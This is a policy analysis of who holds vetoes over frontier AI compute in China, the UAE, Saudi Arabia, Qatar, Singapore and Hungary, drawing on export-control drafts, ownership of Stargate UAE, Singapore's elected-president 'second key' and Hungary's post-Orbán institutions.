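The draft also covers technology for large clusters. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists methods for connecting more than 10,000 AI chips, dividing work among them and keeping the cluster running when some chips fail. Companies would need a licence to export methods that meet certain performance thresholds. The draft's outright bans include tools that write malicious code capable of attacking critical systems, and models trained on "core data", the most sensitive class of data under Chinese law, and offered as services.

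For most models above the thresholds, the rules would depend on how the company makes the model available abroad, according to a Ministry of Commerce question-and-answer statement reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026).

| What the company does with a restricted model | What the draft would require |
|---|---|
| Lets foreign customers use it online | No licence |
| Puts a light version on customers' devices | No licence |
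| Publishes it as open source | Automatic licence |
| Runs it on the company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Installs it on a customer's servers abroad | Ordinary licence |

A Chinese company that runs its own cloud abroad may also need American approval under a US rule on overseas data centres, described in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

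The ministry says that automatic licences would let companies export almost as soon as they report. Colville points out in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that China has no established procedure for automatic licences in technology exports. For goods, they usually take ten working days. Colville adds that in 2025 the Ministry of Commerce held up the world's supply of rare earths by processing ordinary licences slowly. A state that can do this can block exports without refusing a licence.

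### The duty to register

Exporters must register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it to a foreign user or let a foreign owner take control of it. The ministry can extend this requirement to other cases. It covers exports that companies had begun but not finished by 16 October, and exporters must judge for themselves whether it applies. They must state on the form who will receive the technology and what the recipient will use it for.

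The rule on foreign control would apply to another sale like that of Manus. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the list that imposed such a duty, and thinks Beijing is gathering data before it decides what to license. The ministry cites the Foreign Trade Law as its authority and says it acted "with approval", but does not say whose.

Its stated aim is to keep AI safe and under human control. It warns that criminals or hostile groups could use AI to attack infrastructure, defence industries or government systems. This fits the ban on malicious code but little of the rest. *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall*, an opinion column in The Indian Express, objects that technologies for chip design and large clusters carry no such risk and that the same list covers solar panels. According to ChinaTalk, a second purpose is to protect intellectual property, which it quotes Xi as saying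 in 2020 bears on national security.

### Who would grant the licences

The ministries in Beijing write the list, but under rules from 2009 companies apply for licences in their own province. The provincial commerce department reviews the trade side and the provincial science department reviews the technology. They have 30 working days to decide.

The provinces still license exports under central control. In 2020, the central ministries added certain algorithms to the list after the US government threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold the American business. This meant ByteDance had to apply to Beijing's municipal commerce bureau. Under Announcement 48, companies register through the Ministry of Commerce's national platform, so the ministry can see what they plan to export before a province licenses anything.

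A company that is refused a licence has more rights on paper than Meta had. *AI 企业出海（三）* (刘, 蒋 and colleagues, 2026) explains that China has one set of export rules for ordinary technology trade and another for dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Under the Export Control Law, which governs dual-use items, a company can ask the authorities to reconsider a refusal, but their second decision is final. Announcement 48 falls under the ordinary rules, which also let the company go to court. But a judge deciding whether a model ranks in the "global top ten" would have few firm criteria for reviewing the ministry's decision.

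### DeepSeek, MiniMax and the months since

On 22 October, six days after the announcement, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed their registration and the procedures for publishing models and authorizing their use overseas, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). The account added that AI companies could continue business as usual.

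This is evidence that the government wanted to reassure the industry. It is weaker evidence of how licensing will work, because the licence requirement was still a draft and those behind the account have an interest in making the system look easy. On 20 October, DeepSeek had also released DeepInfer, a program that makes AI models run more efficiently. Colville thinks the draft might cover DeepInfer, but cannot tell from the wording.

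The comment period ended on 15 November. *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), which the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer posted on 3 December, still calls the changes a proposal. The registration duty appears to be the only part in force so far.

### Do rival offices hold the leadership back?

Political scientists use the term "fragmented authoritarianism" for a state in which ministries and provinces bargain over policy and bend it to their own interests. If this describes compute policy in China, no one in Beijing can grant or block access to compute without bargaining with others. The Ministry of Commerce wants leverage in trade talks, planners want China to rely on its own technology, AI companies want the best chips, and provinces want investment.

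In November 2026, a year after the order against foreign chips, Reuters reviewed more than 150 Chinese documents and found projects worth more than 23 billion yuan ($3.2 billion) that involved restricted Nvidia chips. Local governments backed some of them, according to Financial Express' *Over $3 billion in China AI projects linked to restricted Nvidia processors*. In Jilin province, a government prospectus from April 2026 described a centre that would combine Nvidia and Chinese chips. Baptista reports in *Factbox-China's $3 billion-plus pipeline of Nvidia-powered AI data centres* that a group led by a subsidiary of a state-owned builder won a contract in July for a centre in Gansu with about 3,072 Nvidia processors.

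These projects suggest that Beijing's preference for Chinese chips had not determined which chips projects in the provinces planned to install. They do not prove that anyone defied the order. The reports don't link the projects to the order, some projects may have been exempt or had no state funding, and the planned chips may not have been delivered.

Companies also had a chance to influence Announcement 48. In June, officials began closed-door talks with firms including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026). The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The draft was much closer to light registration, at least for open models. Lobbying may explain this, or the leadership may have wanted open models to spread all along.

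Under a second reading, this rivalry lasts only until the top leadership takes a position. At a Politburo meeting in April 2025, Xi called for AI hardware and software that China can control by itself, and the order against foreign chips followed in November. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the government was drafting a five-year plan for a national data-centre network, worth about $295 billion, in which 80% of the technology would be Chinese. This reading assumes a more disciplined party than the first does, and Tsebelis's rule that a single disciplined party counts as one veto player supports it.

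The strong form of the second reading goes too far. Xi had taken a position on self-reliance a year before Jilin published its prospectus, but officials still went back and forth over the H200. His position was general and left others to decide which projects could have which chips. In the Manus case, the state was considering the sale of one company, and the sale did not stand. Rivalry seems to matter most when the leadership has set a direction but has not decided the particular case.

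The provinces and companies in these examples resisted Beijing because they wanted more compute than its policy allowed. Such resistance can weaken a ruler's veto, since a cluster may be built despite his wishes, but it doesn't stop him from running a job he wants. None of these cases shows a ministry or province refusing such a job, although a refusal might never become public.

A training run on a known cluster is more like the sale of Manus than a building programme spread across the provinces, because the leadership can name the run, ask about it every day and find out who is delaying it. Rival offices may protect an operator from a vague instruction about compute, but probably not from a direct order to run a particular job.

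## Who controls frontier compute in the Gulf monarchies?

Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and a brother of its president, chairs the company that is building the country's frontier AI cluster. He also chairs the council that regulates AI in Abu Dhabi and a fund that has invested in OpenAI, one of the cluster's two operators. He can settle many decisions about compute alone as long as the president agrees, whereas in China ministries, provinces and companies argue with each other over such decisions.

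The UAE is a federation of seven emirates, each with a hereditary ruler. Abu Dhabi is the largest and has most of the oil. Its ruler, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, has been president of the federation since 2022.

### Who builds, runs and pays for Stargate UAE

Stargate UAE is a planned one-gigawatt cluster on the outskirts of the city of Abu Dhabi. The six companies that announced it in May 2025 said that the AI company G42 would build it, OpenAI and the American cloud company Oracle would operate it, and Nvidia would supply the chips, according to SoftBank's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025). G42 is also paying for it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and G42 will build massive AI data center in Abu Dhabi*. The companies did not say who would own the chips. If G42 owns them, Abu Dhabi already has chips that another host government would have to seize.

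The state also expects to be a customer. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said at the launch that every government agency in the UAE would be able to connect its data to the most advanced AI models. On 2 November 2026, the state oil company ADNOC agreed with G42 and OpenAI to use OpenAI's models for planning oil production and transport, according to UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It is unclear whether that work will run on Stargate UAE.

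MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment company, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, EnterpriseAM reports. In February 2026 it co-led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic, though no Gulf investor owns as much as 5% of the company. The Edge Malaysia reported in 2024, citing unnamed people, that Abu Dhabi's government would supply MGX's initial capital. The UAE also agreed to invest in OpenAI's data centres in the United States, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*.

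### How much of it exists

Construction started in 2025 under Khazna, G42's data-centre subsidiary. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) described the first phase, a 200-megawatt fifth of the site, as on schedule for 2026. The Abu Dhabi state fund Mubadala expected that phase to be complete in the third quarter of 2026, according to Cabral's *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*. It was almost finished in October, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*, which quotes an executive as saying that work never stopped during the war with Iran.

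Two hundred megawatts is about a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for the New Carlisle campus in the United States. The full gigawatt would roughly match New Carlisle today, but the largest campus will probably be bigger than that by the time G42 finishes.

Stargate UAE is only the first part of a planned five-gigawatt campus. At full capacity, the campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of current demand (Zanon 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). The campus's cost is uncertain. In January, the UAE's AI minister said it would cost more than $30 billion, but Reuters later put the cost of the first gigawatt alone at $30 billion.

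The war began in February 2026. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces released a video that presented Stargate UAE as a possible target. The site is near an air base that hosts American troops. In September, Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* cited six unnamed people who said the government was revising the five-gigawatt plan. Four of them expected a network of data centres across the country instead of a single campus. The first phase would go ahead with better protection from air attack.

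Officials were also considering underground sites, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. G42 said work was progressing as planned, and Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a decision.

If the government spreads the project out, compute controls will be harder to apply. An inspector or a foreign partner can watch one campus more easily than a dozen sites, some of them inside mountains. If one operator refused a job, the ruler could also move it to a site run by another.

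### One official in most of the roles

Tahnoun controls G42, according to Reuters, and chairs its board. The previous president made him national security adviser by decree in 2016, and Sheikh Mohamed made him deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi by decree in 2023. He also chairs the emirate's largest sovereign wealth fund and the country's largest bank, according to Outlook India's *Who Is Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed?*.

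Abu Dhabi's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council has the best claim to regulate Stargate UAE. Sheikh Mohamed created it by law in January 2024 to set policy on AI research, infrastructure and investment, and appointed Tahnoun as chairman and his own son Khaled, the crown prince of Abu Dhabi, as vice-chairman, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, is a member. The media office later said that the council had "driven the regulation" of AI in the emirate. Two months after its creation, the council set up MGX with G42 and Mubadala as partners, according to the UAE Embassy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

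| Role | Who fills it | Tahnoun's position |
|---|---|---|
| Builder and funder | G42 | Chairman |
| Regulator | Abu Dhabi's AI council | Chairman |
| Investor in AI companies | MGX | Chairman |
| Customers | Government agencies and state companies | Deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi |
| Security | National security adviser | Holds the post |
| Operators | OpenAI and Oracle | None, though MGX has invested in OpenAI |

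Peng Xiao, Jassem Al Zaabi and Mubadala's chief executive, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, sit with Tahnoun on the council and on the boards of G42 and MGX, according to the published member lists. If the council ever had to decide whether G42 should run a dangerous computing job, these four would be ruling on a company whose board they sit on.

### What a veto checks when the government's company owns the site

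Tahnoun would control three of the four signatures if a large training run at Stargate UAE needed approval from the AI council, G42, the national security adviser and OpenAI. He could start any run alone if three signatures were enough, and only OpenAI could stop him if all four were required, although this hypothetical arrangement looks reasonable on paper because it includes a regulator, an owner, a security official and a foreign company.

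The usefulness of the government's veto therefore depends on who wants the run. If someone at OpenAI wanted to use the cluster for a coup in another country, Abu Dhabi could refuse, which would be a real check. The overlap of roles might even help in this case, because a regulator usually knows little about a run beyond what the developer discloses, while G42 has staff on the site and MGX has an investor's access to the companies.

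The same overlap gives Abu Dhabi reasons to approve. Refusing a paying tenant's run would cost G42 money and could reduce the value of MGX's investments. In Tsebelis's terms, a regulator with a stake in the tenant's success has an ideal point closer to the tenant's, so its veto is more likely to be absorbed.

The veto does not constrain a training run that the government itself wants. If a state agency wanted to train a system to predict which officers or officials might be disloyal, the agency would apply, G42 would provide the site and the council would consent. The same family controls all three. Only OpenAI and Oracle would have both a reason to refuse and some ability to do so, but their engineers would be working in Abu Dhabi, where the government commands the police.

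In one case, the veto could stop a run that G42 wanted. If the president feared that his brother Tahnoun was using the cluster to build up his own power, he could give the key to somebody else, perhaps Khaled. This would restrain Tahnoun and give the president more control.

### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Fewer people control compute in Saudi Arabia than in Abu Dhabi. The Saudi AI company Humain belongs to the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman has been prime minister since 2022, so he heads the government that would regulate a cluster owned by the fund. In Abu Dhabi, Tahnoun controls G42 but is not the emirate's ruler.

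Humain planned in 2025 to build 1.9 gigawatts of capacity by 2030, but it is behind Abu Dhabi. Its campus at Neom, on the Red Sea coast, should reach 360 megawatts, and the first 100 were under construction in October 2026, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom*. The Dutch company Nebius has signed a preliminary agreement to use up to half of those 100 megawatts from late 2027. Humain and Nvidia also plan to install about 27,000 chips elsewhere in Saudi Arabia, starting with about 6,000, partly for Humain's own cloud service, where Humain can run jobs without a foreign operator's agreement.

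Qatar's known role in frontier AI is mainly as an investor. Its sovereign wealth fund holds a small stake in Anthropic, which gives Qatar a financial interest in what Anthropic trains but no power to start or stop a training run.

### Benefits that the ruler can take back

Gulf governments can give residents access to AI as a gift, like the public jobs that Meng and colleagues describe. OpenAI said in 2025 that the UAE would be the first country to enable ChatGPT nationwide. Residents may find this access very useful, but it gives them no say over what else the cluster runs, and the government can withdraw it.

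The AI council has the same defect at a higher level, because the ruler chooses its members. Sheikh Mohamed appointed six people in 2024 and has since reissued the membership by resolution at least twice, once with nine members, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office, and once with eleven. A member who voted against a run the ruler wanted could be left off the next list.

The exceptions would be people with resources of their own, who in a Gulf monarchy are mostly the ruler's relatives, the rulers of other emirates and foreign investors. The US government is also an exception, because it decides which American chips reach the Gulf.

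### What relatives can refuse

Gulf rulers have reason to keep their relatives content, because ruling families have removed rulers before. In Saudi Arabia, senior princes and clerics deposed King Saud in 1964 and replaced him with his brother Faisal. Sheikh Zayed, the father of Mohamed and Tahnoun, replaced his brother as ruler of Abu Dhabi in 1966 with the support of the family and of Britain. In Qatar, Hamad bin Khalifa took power from his father in 1995 while his father was abroad.

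When Sheikh Mohamed made his son Khaled crown prince in 2023, passing over his own brothers, he promoted three of them on the same day, including Tahnoun, apparently as compensation. Whether the promotions also count as power-sharing depends on what Tahnoun could do if Sheikh Mohamed took his posts away. Tahnoun oversees about $1.5 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *How this ‘$1 trillion' UAE Prince is steering Abu Dhabi' post-war approach*, and knows the security services well. But much of that money belongs to the state, and Sheikh Mohamed can dismiss him by decree.

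The war gives some evidence of Tahnoun's influence. Abu Dhabi at first took one of the hardest positions of any Arab state towards Iran and carried out its own strikes. According to a Bloomberg report relayed by Hindustan Times, Tahnoun argued for a more pragmatic approach, played a central part in the change of policy and opened direct channels to Iran's leaders. This suggests that a senior brother can change the president's mind, but it doesn't show that he could refuse the president, because the change came after Iran's attacks had stopped, when the president had his own reasons to want better relations.

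Saudi Arabia is a harder test. Until 2017, different branches of its royal family commanded separate forces, the kind of arrangement Meng and colleagues would expect to restrain a ruler. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Nayef ran the Interior Ministry, Prince Miteb bin Abdullah commanded the National Guard, and Mohammed bin Salman, the king's son, was defence minister.

In June 2017, King Salman dismissed Mohammed bin Nayef and made his own son crown prince. The Allegiance Council, a body of princes that approves successions, endorsed the change, with 31 of its 34 members in favor. In July, the king moved domestic intelligence and counterterrorism from the Interior Ministry to a new agency that reported to him. In November, he dismissed Miteb, whom the authorities held in a Riyadh hotel along with many other princes, ministers and businessmen. Neither the Interior Ministry's forces nor the National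 Guard fought for their former commanders.

If Miteb had held a compute key in May 2017, he would have lost it by the end of the year. The king removed his relatives one at a time, so each had to decide whether to fight when the others had already lost or stayed out of it. Having troops did not solve this coordination problem, which Boix and Svolik describe.

The Saudi case may be a weaker guide to Abu Dhabi than it seems. By 2017, most of the senior Saudi princes who could once have called the family together had died, and the next generation consisted of many cousins with competing claims. Abu Dhabi's leading figures are a small group of brothers who have worked together for decades. They may find it easier to unite against a ruler who mistreats one of them, but they may also agree with him about nearly everything, in which case their consent adds little to his. Either way, relatives protect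 the family's share of power. A brother might refuse a run that would make him dispensable, but he has no obvious reason to refuse one that would help the government monitor its critics.

### The seven rulers

The UAE's highest federal body, the Supreme Council, consists of the rulers of the seven emirates. It elects the president, and its substantive decisions need five of the seven votes, including those of Abu Dhabi and Dubai. Abu Dhabi and Dubai can therefore each block a decision alone, as can any three of the other emirates together. If the Supreme Council held the key to Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi's ruler, Sheikh Mohamed, could stop a run alone but would need four other rulers to start one.

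The Supreme Council, however, does not decide matters of compute. The constitution leaves each emirate the powers it does not assign to the federation, and Sheikh Mohamed created the AI council as ruler of Abu Dhabi rather than as president, so he did not need any other ruler's vote to issue the law or make the appointments.

The other emirates try to influence Abu Dhabi. During the war, officials from Dubai and Sharjah pressed for better relations with Iran, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Cypriot news site Philenews. Dubai had a particular interest in peace because it depends on foreign companies and residents. But these emirates would find it hard to refuse Abu Dhabi, because the smaller ones rely on federal money that comes largely from Abu Dhabi, and Dubai needed $10 billion from it during its debt crisis in 2009.

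The plan to disperse the campus could slightly strengthen the rulers of the other emirates. The country's mountains are in the north and northeast, partly in Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah. If G42 built data centres there, it would need land from another ruler, who might get a share of the revenue or a say over the site in return. Only a say over the site would be a compute key, and the federal armed forces, which Sheikh Mohamed commands, could still take the site.

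### What investors can punish

Foreign companies have invested heavily in G42. Microsoft announced in 2024 that it would invest $1.5 billion for a minority stake, and its president, Brad Smith, sits on G42's board. He can object to a decision and resign publicly if the board ignores him, which might make other American companies hesitate. The Gulf states have long presented themselves as safe places to do business, and after the Iranian attacks they need investors' confidence more than before.

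This gives Abu Dhabi a strong reason not to seize OpenAI's models or force its engineers to work. Either breach would be easy to recognize, and every other foreign company in the country would wonder whether it was next. Abu Dhabi has less reason to avoid a secret run for the security services, which would break no contract with an investor, might bring in revenue, and would draw no objection from Smith unless someone told him about it.

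Investors may also forgive more than a ruler would expect. In October 2018, after Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in Istanbul, many Western executives withdrew from the Public Investment Fund's annual conference in Riyadh, but many of them returned a year later. The fund's AI company now partners with Nvidia, AMD and Amazon.

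## What restraint survives in dominant-party systems?

Voters can remove the ruler in a dominant-party system, but not in China or the Gulf monarchies. Malaysia's prime minister Najib Razak lost office in 2018 and later went to prison for corruption. Viktor Orbán lost in Hungary in April 2026 after 16 years in power. An official who holds a compute key in such a state may outlast the ruler she refuses, and one who signs an unlawful order may have to explain it to the next government.

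Foreign companies trust Singapore's judges with contract disputes, but the governing People's Action Party has restricted their role in political cases. In December 1988, the Court of Appeal ruled that judges could examine the government's grounds for detaining people without trial. Within two months, the party, which held all but one of the elected seats in Parliament, had amended the constitution and the security law to confine judges to checking procedure. It needed no other party's votes, because the *Constitution of the Republic of Singapore* lets two-thirds of the elected members pass an amendment.

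An operator in Singapore could probably win a lawsuit over an electricity bill, but it would have a much weaker case if the government refused a training run on national security grounds.

None of the three largest sites on Epoch AI's list is in a dominant-party system. Singapore is a major data-centre hub, but in 2024 its government counted only about 1.4 gigawatts of capacity across more than 70 data centres of all kinds, while the New Carlisle campus alone has about one gigawatt. That year the government also planned to allow at least 300 megawatts more. Land and electricity are scarce in Singapore, so the government stopped approving new data centres from 2019 to 2022, and in 2023 it chose just four proposals, totalling about 80 megawatts. It can therefore veto a cluster before anyone builds it. Many companies have built across the border in Malaysia instead, which has changed governments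 several times since 2018 and no longer counts as a dominant-party system.

### Why allies trust the party more than the ruler

*Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* (Magaloni, 2008) uses a simple game to explain why a ruler can't just buy loyalty. In the game, a potential rival decides whether to build a secret organization, the ruler decides whether to pay him, and the rival then decides whether to rebel.

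Suppose holding office is worth 100. A rival who stays loyal has no means of rebelling, so the ruler can keep all 100 and give him nothing instead of 10.

If an ally spends 5 on a conspiracy, he might gain control of a tenth of the state, worth 10, and a 40% chance of winning all of it, worth 100, in a rebellion that costs him another 15. Rebelling is then worth 40 − 5 − 15 = 20 to him, and holding back is worth 10 − 5 = 5. A payment of 10 raises these figures to 30 and 15, so he still rebels. The ruler therefore can't buy off strong allies and has no reason to pay weak ones.

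A party can solve this problem if the ruler lets it decide who gets which office. Members can then expect a minor post and later a better one if they wait, and they would lose these prospects by conspiring. The ruler can still purge a few of them, but if he purges too many, the others stop expecting to be promoted.

Multiparty elections give senior members of the ruling party more leverage, because they can leave and run against the ruler without organizing a coup. In Malaysia, for example, Mahathir Mohamad, who had been prime minister for 22 years, left the ruling party in 2016 and led the opposition to victory over it in 2018.

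Magaloni's data for 1950 to 2000 fit the theory. Half of the military regimes had fallen after five years, half of the dominant-party autocracies (among which she counts Singapore) after about 20, and half of the regimes that allowed only one party after about 30. Each year, a dominant-party autocracy had a 1.9% chance of becoming a democracy, compared with 0.7% for a one-party regime. Magaloni calls this evidence preliminary, and the end of the Cold War changed many regimes at once.

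Magaloni expects courts and legislatures to serve whoever appoints them, so they would probably provide little restraint. The theory also concerns only promises to party members. A powerful minister with a compute key might therefore block only the runs that threatened her own position, as a Gulf ruler's relatives might.

### Singapore's second key

Singapore has tried to give a veto to someone outside the cabinet. Lee Kuan Yew, its first prime minister, proposed an elected president in the early 1980s, and Parliament created the office in 1991. The president can veto appointments to key public posts and the spending of past reserves, but cannot spend the reserves. The *Ministerial Statement by Minister for Finance to Parliament on 17 August 1999* (Singapore Ministry of Finance, 1999) called this power the president's "second key".

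When a new government takes office after an election, everything earlier governments saved becomes past reserves, and ministers need the president's consent to draw on it. They can spend what they save during their own term without that consent.

Singapore's Council of Presidential Advisers both advises and restrains the president. According to the government's *White Paper on the Review of Specific Aspects of the Elected Presidency* (2016), the council's planners wanted it to be "a check on the exercise of the President's powers". At the time of the review, the president had to consult the council on only some financial matters and appointments, according to The Straits Times (2016). If a majority of the council supported his veto, Parliament could not override it.

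A reform later that year required the president to consult the council on all financial matters and key appointments. If he vetoes something against its advice, two-thirds of Parliament can override him. The president chooses three of the eight members, the prime minister chooses three, and the chief justice and the head of the Public Service Commission choose one each. To win the council's majority support, the president must persuade at least two members he did not choose. Otherwise the PAP, which has always had two-thirds of the elected seats, can overrule him.

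The PAP can also change the presidency. A clause in the 1991 amendment would have required a referendum before Parliament could reduce the president's powers without his consent, but the government did not bring that clause into force. In 1995, a constitutional tribunal ruled that the president could not veto an amendment that reduced his own veto power.

### The president who asked for a list

Ong Teng Cheong, the first elected president, had been deputy prime minister and chairman of the PAP, so in Tsebelis's terms the government could expect to absorb his veto. But Ong took the job seriously. In a 2000 interview, reprinted by The Online Citizen as *President Ong's interview with Asiaweek revisited* (2009), he said he had asked for information about the reserves when he took office in 1993 and waited three years for it.

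Even then, he said, the list of government properties was incomplete. He had one administrator and two part-timers from the auditor-general's office to check it. He learned from a newspaper that the government would let DBS Bank buy the Post Office Savings Bank, whose reserves he was supposed to protect.

The Ministry of Finance gave a different account. It said that Ong's office asked for a list of physical assets on 18 June 1996 and that officials supplied lists of land and buildings by 14 August. Ong had complained of an estimate that the list would take 52 man-years. The ministry said the estimate was 56 man-years and was for valuing some 50,000 parcels of land, a step the attorney-general's office thought unnecessary.

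The ministry's statement gives precise dates for this one request but does not cover what Ong asked for in 1993, so both accounts may be partly right. By both accounts, he spent about half of his six-year term without a list of the land and buildings he was protecting.

Ong's one reported refusal concerned the Central Provident Fund Board, which manages compulsory pension savings. In November 1996, the board submitted a budget with a surplus of S$23 million and capital spending of S$27 million. Ong's advisers thought the S$4 million shortfall would come from past reserves. The board replied that it had already deducted S$11 million for depreciation, which is not a cash payment, so it would have 23 + 11 − 27 = S$7 million in cash left over.

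Ong still planned to publish his opinion that the budget would draw on past reserves. The prime minister replied the next day, asking him to wait and suggesting an expert ruling. Ong agreed to wait but withheld his approval for almost six weeks before accepting the board's accounting method. The board seems to have been right on the figures. But the prime minister's quick reply suggests that the government worried about a public objection even when it was sure of its case.

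The government and President Ong also disagreed about what the veto covered. The government treated interest and dividends from past reserves as current income, which it could spend without the president's consent. In 1992 it had decided to lock up this income, but it dropped the plan when its forecasts worsened. Ong and his advisers suggested locking up half, and later constitutional amendments did roughly that, so he seems to have had some influence beyond his veto.

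When Ong considered running again in 1999, the cabinet decided not to support him. He did not run, partly because his wife was ill, and the government's preferred candidate, S. R. Nathan, won unopposed.

### Requests the presidents approved

Later presidents approved every publicly known request to use past reserves:

| Years | Purpose | Amount approved or first sought | Amount used |
|---|---|---|---|
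| 2008–2010 | Guarantee for bank deposits | S$150 billion | None |
| 2009 | Wage subsidies and business loans | S$4.9 billion | S$4.0 billion |
| 2020–2022 | Response to COVID-19 | S$52.0 billion | S$40.0 billion |

The guarantee amount comes from *Singapore's Reserves Your Questions Answered*, the 2009 figures from *How are Past Reserves protected?* and the COVID-19 figures from *Utilisation of Draw on Past Reserves FY2020–FY2022* (2023), all by the Ministry of Finance. According to the ministry's *What are the reserves used for?*, the government returned the 2009 money but does not expect to return the rest.

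We can infer little from these approvals about how strong the veto is. The requests came during a financial crisis and a pandemic, when an independent president would probably have agreed too. Ministers may also have held back weaker requests because they needed consent, and that restraint would leave no public record.

The choice of candidates gives more reason for doubt. Four of the five elected presidents had been PAP politicians. To qualify automatically, a business leader once had to have run a company with S$100 million in paid-up capital. In 2016, Parliament changed this to S$500 million in shareholders' equity. It also reserved an election for any main ethnic group that had not held the presidency for five terms, which the government said would ensure that minorities could win. The 2017 election was open only to Malay candidates, and Halimah Yacob, a former PAP speaker of Parliament,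 took office without a vote because no one else qualified.

### What a similar office could do for compute

Nobody has proposed an elected president with a veto over compute, but Singapore's experience suggests that the holder of such a veto would need protection from removal. Singapore's Parliament can remove the president only after a tribunal finds against him, and only by a three-quarters vote. An elected veto holder with a fixed term would be more secure than a member of Abu Dhabi's AI council, whom the ruler can decline to reappoint.

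The keyholder would also need information that he doesn't have to request. Singapore's constitution requires the heads of important state bodies to declare whether their budgets are likely to draw on past reserves, and board members must report transactions that would do so. A compute law could require an operator's executives to declare the purpose of every large run and report runs that others had concealed. The keyholder would have to take the operator's word unless he had engineers who could compare these declarations with the cluster's records, work that Ong's three assistants could not have done.

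The law would have to define which runs need consent, and a ruler could exploit the definition by splitting one run into several smaller ones or exempting work for the security services. Singapore's government could similarly spend investment income outside the president's veto. The keyholder should also be free to publish an objection, since publicity might deter a government that could easily override him.

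Compute is harder to guard than money. A government can repay reserves that it spent improperly, but once an improper training run has produced a model, the government can copy it and use it for years. A president responsible for guarding compute would therefore have to find out about the run before it finished.

### Hungary's appointees after the defeat

Hungary was only loosely a dominant-party system, because Orbán's party, Fidesz, governed for 16 years rather than decades. But Fidesz's defeat shows what can happen to captured institutions when the ruling party loses. Critics accused Orbán of controlling the press, writing election laws in his favour and limiting the courts' independence, according to ABC Color's *El Parlamento húngaro elegirá el martes al jefe del Estado* (2026).

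Many officials chosen under Fidesz had terms that outlasted its government. The head of the supreme court was due to stay until January 2030 and the head of the media authority until the end of that year, according to Magyar Nemzet's *Ma jár le Magyar Péter ultimátuma, Sulyok Tamásék még nem mondtak le* (2026).

In April 2026, Péter Magyar's party Tisza won with 53% of the vote. The election rules that had favoured Fidesz turned this into a majority large enough to amend the constitution, according to Antena 3's *Președintele Ungariei refuză să plece și atacă noul guvern*. Magyar told leading officials from the Orbán era to resign by the end of May. The president, Tamás Sulyok, and the heads of the supreme court, prosecution service and media authority stayed in office.

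Sulyok turned to the Constitutional Court, whose president, Péter Polt, was an Orbán ally. A legal expert from Tisza complained that the court had taken up the case with "unprecedented speed", according to HVG's *A Tisza jogi szakértője Sulyok ügyéről* (2026).

In July, Parliament voted 139 to 6 for a constitutional amendment ending Sulyok's term, on the ground that society had lost confidence in him. Fidesz boycotted the vote. Magyar threatened to impeach Sulyok if he refused to sign, according to Lidovky.cz's *Maďarský prezident podepsal svůj konec ve funkci* (2026). Sulyok signed, and his term ended on 19 July, according to Pester Lloyd's *Sulyok unterzeichnet seine eigene Absetzung* (2026).

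The amendment restored the Constitutional Court's power to review budget laws but also cut short several judges' terms. One left in July, and Polt and three others were to leave in August. Parliament elected the first replacement, the law professor Pál Sonnevend, days after Tisza nominated him. According to ČT24's *Maďarský parlament schválil nového ústavního soudce*, Amnesty International objected that a single party had again chosen a judge without consulting anyone.

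Sulyok told Politico that Tisza wanted to concentrate more power in 16 weeks than Fidesz had in 16 years. Márton Hajdu, a Tisza member of Parliament, replied that Sulyok had never defended checks and balances while Orbán was dismantling them. Jaraczewski (2026), in *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots*, considers the government's course perilous and asks whether Magyar will break the rule of law while restoring it. Hajdu explains well why these officials did not restrain Orbán. But their removal means that Tisza's own appointees can expect no more protection against the next two-thirds majority than these officials had against this one.

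If Orbán had given a loyal official a veto over large AI runs until 2030, the official would probably have approved every run Orbán wanted. The veto would have mattered only after the election, when the official could have used it against Magyar. Magyar could have dismissed the official or abolished the veto if he had two-thirds of the seats, but with a narrower majority he might have had to negotiate with Orbán's appointee over every large run for more than three years.

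## Does the key serve only to keep the regime in power?

A loyal official with a veto over large AI runs could have served Orbán's party both in office and after its defeat. A critic of government keys could argue that in states without separation of powers, such keys will never do anything else. The argument has three premises:

1. The keyholder does what the ruler wants.
2. The ruler puts staying in office before everything else.
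3. The key lets the ruler do something he could not do before, or do it more cheaply.

The critic concludes that the key serves only regime entrenchment, which means making the removal or replacement of the present rulers less likely.

The first premise is largely true in China and the Gulf monarchies, where the ruler can dismiss almost anyone who might hold a key. The exceptions are appointees who outlast him and people he can't safely punish, such as a general with loyal troops.

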